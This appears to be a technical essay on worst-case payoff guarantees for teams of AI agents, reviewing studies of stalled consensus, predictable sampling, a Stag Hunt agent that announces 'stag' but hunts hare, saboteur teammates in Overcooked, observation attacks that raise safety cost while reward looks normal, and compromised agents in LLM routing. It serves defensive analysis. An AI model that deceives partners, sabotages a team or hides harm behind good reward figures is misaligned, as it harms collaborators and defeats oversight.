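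Omitting an outcome can do similar harm. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a number when no agent had a reason to prefer one to another. The groups did not reliably agree even without hostile agents, and they did worse when they were larger or had a few hostile members. Most failures were timeouts and stalls, and relatively few groups settled on a corrupted value.

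A developer who averages payoffs only over finished runs would miss these failures. If a finished run is worth 10, a stalled run is worth −5 and a fifth of runs stall, the average payoff is 10 over finished runs but 7 over all runs. If an opponent can cause a stall in any run, the worst-case payoff is −5.

### Random choices that others can predict

A language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word. An opponent with the same model and input can then predict its action, except when small numerical differences between runs change the output. The guarantee in Harsanyi's game falls from 3/2 to 1, as it does whenever the opponent can see the draw.

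Raising the temperature does not solve this, because the model's probabilities come from its training and prompt and may not match those from the linear programme. It is safer to have ordinary code draw the action and to keep the result out of every message and log that the other agents can read.

An occasional leak reduces the guarantee gradually. Suppose the others see the draw with probability s, and the designated agent plays Top with probability p, where p is at most 1/4. Its guaranteed expected payoff in Harsanyi's game is then

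1 + p(2 − 3s).

If s is below 2/3, the agent should still play Top with probability 1/4. If s is above 2/3, it should always play Bottom, which guarantees 1 even when the others see everything.

### An agent that does not follow the strategy

In some games, a player can secure its maximin value with an obvious choice that requires neither calculation nor randomness. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language models play such a game, a five-round Stag Hunt. In each round, every player announced one word and then chose what to hunt. Players who hunted hare received 3 whatever the others did, while those who hunted stag received 10 if all four players did so and 0 otherwise. The prompt explained the payoffs, so each model had the information to secure its maximin value of 3 per round.

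When nobody had instructions to deceive, the models averaged 8.0 per round over 20 trials. In another 20 trials, one player always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The other players averaged 1.5, half of what they could have guaranteed themselves. Hunting stag was a reasonable risk in the first round, when 98% of them did so. But 38% still hunted stag in the fifth round, after the deceiver had hunted hare four times.

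The four models in that group date from 2024 and behaved very differently. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and together averaged 2.42. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45. The number of players also mattered. In later tests, GPT-4o settled on hare in all 27 of its four-player trials, but in only 10 of 27 trials with five or six players. A developer therefore cannot assume that an agent tested in one group will behave the same way in a larger one.

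The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When the prompt said that each player could see only its two neighbours' messages, the models averaged 2.4 with no deceiver present, again less than they could have secured. They averaged 10 when the same restriction applied but the prompt did not mention it. That prompt also left out the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning the restriction.

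In game theory, an announcement that binds nobody and doesn't itself affect payoffs cannot lower the worst-case payoff of a fixed strategy. But a language model takes the announcement as input, and its choice may change as a result. The other agents' messages must then count as actions, so the model's worst-case payoff is the minimum over everything they might write as well as everything they might do.

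Suppose the agent departs from its strategy with probability at most d, and no payoff is lower than W. Its expected payoff is then at least

(1 − d) × floor(x₁) + dW.

In the doorway game, a robot that should always yield but goes 2% of the time has a guaranteed expected payoff of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. This guarantee holds only if the robot goes at most 2% of the time whatever messages the other robot sends. A rate measured with friendly partners does not support the guarantee if a hostile partner can write a message that makes the robot go every time.

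Theorems about groups have the same weakness. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while hostile agents interfered. Some groups failed even though they had few enough hostile agents for agreement to be theoretically achievable. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and nothing ensured that the models followed one. The paper also considers a filter against extreme proposals. The hostile agents did not know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, so their behaviour is a weak test of how well it would work against an attacker that knew about it.

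An instruction can also get lost before it reaches the agent that should follow it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests whether constraints and marked data survive as agents pass information along. The pattern of connections between agents explained 7–40% of the variation in whether information survived several steps. The weak point was an agent that combined several inputs, because it tended to drop a constraint that appeared in only a minority of them. If the guarantee depends on a rule such as "always submit directly", the software that executes the agent's actions should enforce it.

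### Tests with faulty and hostile partners

An experiment measures an agent's payoff only against the partners the researchers chose. Apart from sampling error, the agent's floor is no higher than its worst test result and may be far lower. Tests can show that an agent is fragile, but they can establish a floor only if they cover every action the others could take.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested 13 models with partners that were unreliable but not hostile. A main agent had to decide which of three candidates, if any, met a set of conditions, and then calculate a figure for that candidate. Its partners held the necessary records. Each of the 1,000 tasks came in four versions. In one, every partner was reliable. In the other three, one partner at first either answered about the wrong context (such as the wrong month), left out a necessary detail,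 or did not reply. That partner would supply the correct information if the main agent followed up properly.

These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Main agent | All reliable | Wrong context | Missing detail | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
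| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 87.5 |

Scores in the first column don't predict the other scores well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 with reliable colleagues but got half as many answers right when one colleague reported on the wrong context. In more than half of those tasks, it never asked for a correction.

Even the best of these scores is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with hostile partners. Huang and colleagues designed the tasks so that no agent can determine the answer without the facts each necessary partner holds. A hostile partner could withhold those facts or keep giving false ones, and the main agent could then do no better than guess or decline to answer. The minimum score it can guarantee therefore depends on the value of those two options.

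In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested harmful partners in 720 episodes of a four-player version of the kitchen game Overcooked. They used three kinds of misaligned agent, including one whose words did not match its actions and one that took over other players' roles. The teams eventually identified nearly all of the misaligned agents, but they recovered only when a single message both named the agent responsible and explained what was going wrong.

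Directly prompting the agents to name the source of the trouble helped in the hardest case, but it lowered the performance of teams without a saboteur by 37.5%. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how often a teammate is harmful.

The structure of the team also affects how much damage a faulty member does. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers introduced mistakes into agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchical team and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Agents that challenged or reviewed others' work corrected up to 96.4% of the errors. A program inserted these mistakes, whereas an adversary would look for mistakes that reviewers miss.

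A developer also cannot rely on evidence about how people cope with disruptions. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) put people and GPT-4-based agents through the same disruptions and found a clear difference in their behaviour.

### A bound on the harm from manipulated agents

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) combine an attack experiment with a proof. They study teams of agents that learned by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. An attacker slightly alters what some agents observe to make them choose harmful actions.

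The proof limits how much the safety cost can rise. Suppose the attacker can alter the observations of m agents by at most z each. Let L measure how sharply an agent's action probabilities respond to its observations, so that a change of z shifts them by at most Lz. Let B be the most that changing one agent's action can change the team's expected future cost. The increase from a single step of the attack is then at most

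2m²zLB.

This comes from multiplying two limits. The joint action probabilities of the manipulated agents shift by at most mLz, and changing all their actions changes the cost by at most mB. The factor of 2 comes from how the proof adds up changes in probability.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker changes only observations, never by more than z, and leaves the remaining agents' observations alone.
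- All the agents keep following their trained policies, and they choose their actions independently given what they observe.
- L and B are valid limits in every situation the team might meet.

A hostile agent that picks its own actions violates the second assumption. The bound therefore covers a well-meaning agent with a manipulated sensor, but not an unknown agent from another developer.

The same assumptions give a tighter bound that does not appear in the paper. If the agents' observations are altered one at a time, each alteration shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most Lz. That agent's action affects the cost by at most B, so each alteration adds at most LzB. The total is at most mLzB, which is 2m times smaller than the published bound and grows in proportion to m instead of m². The assumptions therefore do not support Zhu and colleagues' suggestion, based on the m², that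 manipulating more agents may raise costs more than altering observations more strongly.

Their measurements do not suggest growth with m² either. The next table gives the average safety cost in a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, under the version of their attack that directly targets the safety cost.

| Training method | No attack | One agent manipulated | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
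| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

Manipulating three agents raised the cost by 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as manipulating one. If the increase grew with m², where m is the number of manipulated agents, it would have been nine times as large.

In all 12 attacks in the table, the average reward was higher than without an attack, so a developer who monitored only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong. Testing with random noise would also have been misleading, because noise of the same size left the MAPPO-Lag team's cost at zero even when it affected three agents.

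Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to a whole episode, but the resulting bound can easily exceed the worst possible cost. Suppose the safety cost is at most 1 per step and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so the total cannot exceed 100. With one manipulated agent, z = 0.06, L = 1 and B = 100, their formula allows the total to rise by about 15,500. A formula in their appendix for attacks of limited length approaches 1,200 as the attack grows longer, and calculating the bound by altering one agent at a time gives 600. All three figures are above 100, so none provides a useful guarantee here. The tightest would drop below 100 only if the attacker could shift the agent's action probabilities by less than 1%.

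The experiment gives a lower limit on how much harm the attack can do, and the theorem gives an upper limit if its assumptions hold. The gap between the two is too wide for a developer to promise a useful limit on that harm.

### A cap on one agent's influence

In *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* (ICML 2026), Wang, Shen and colleagues claim that their framework, SRLA, prevents a compromised agent from dominating decisions. SRLA routes work among several language models and combines their outputs. It treats the agents as a traffic network in which the delay at each point combines prediction loss with congestion. A leader fixes a layout of parallel paths, which bounds the price of anarchy by a constant. The abstract states that this bound also caps any single agent's worst-case influence.

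That last step does not follow from a price-of-anarchy bound alone. The price of anarchy concerns equilibria, in which every agent pursues its own interest. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) describes it as measuring the inefficiency caused by drivers' selfish routing. A compromised agent, however, may be willing to make itself worse off.

Suppose nine agents each incur a cost of 1 if a tenth agent checks their work honestly, and 1,000 if it approves everything. The tenth agent's own cost is 0 if it checks honestly and 1 if it approves everything. At the only equilibrium, it checks honestly and the total cost is 9, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, its best possible value. But an attacker that takes over the tenth agent can raise the total to 9,001 by approving everything.

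A limit on each agent's weight in the combined output would support the claim better. SRLA does weight its agents, using leverage scores, which measure how strongly one input can affect a fitted result, and the abstract claims that the resulting weights are robust. Suppose the system averages the agents' predicted probabilities and gives the compromised agent a weight of at most w. If the other agents' average gives the true outcome a probability of q, the combined prediction gives it at least (1 − w)q. The system's log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, therefore rises by at most

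−ln(1 − w).

This is about 0.11 when w is 0.1 and 0.69 when w is 0.5, and it holds whatever the compromised agent predicts.

The limit must apply to the highest weight the software ever allows, because an agent could predict accurately until its weight was high and then start to mislead. If one owner controls three agents, the limit must apply to the sum of their weights. The formula covers only prediction loss, so a compromised agent could still delay the system by answering slowly or not at all.
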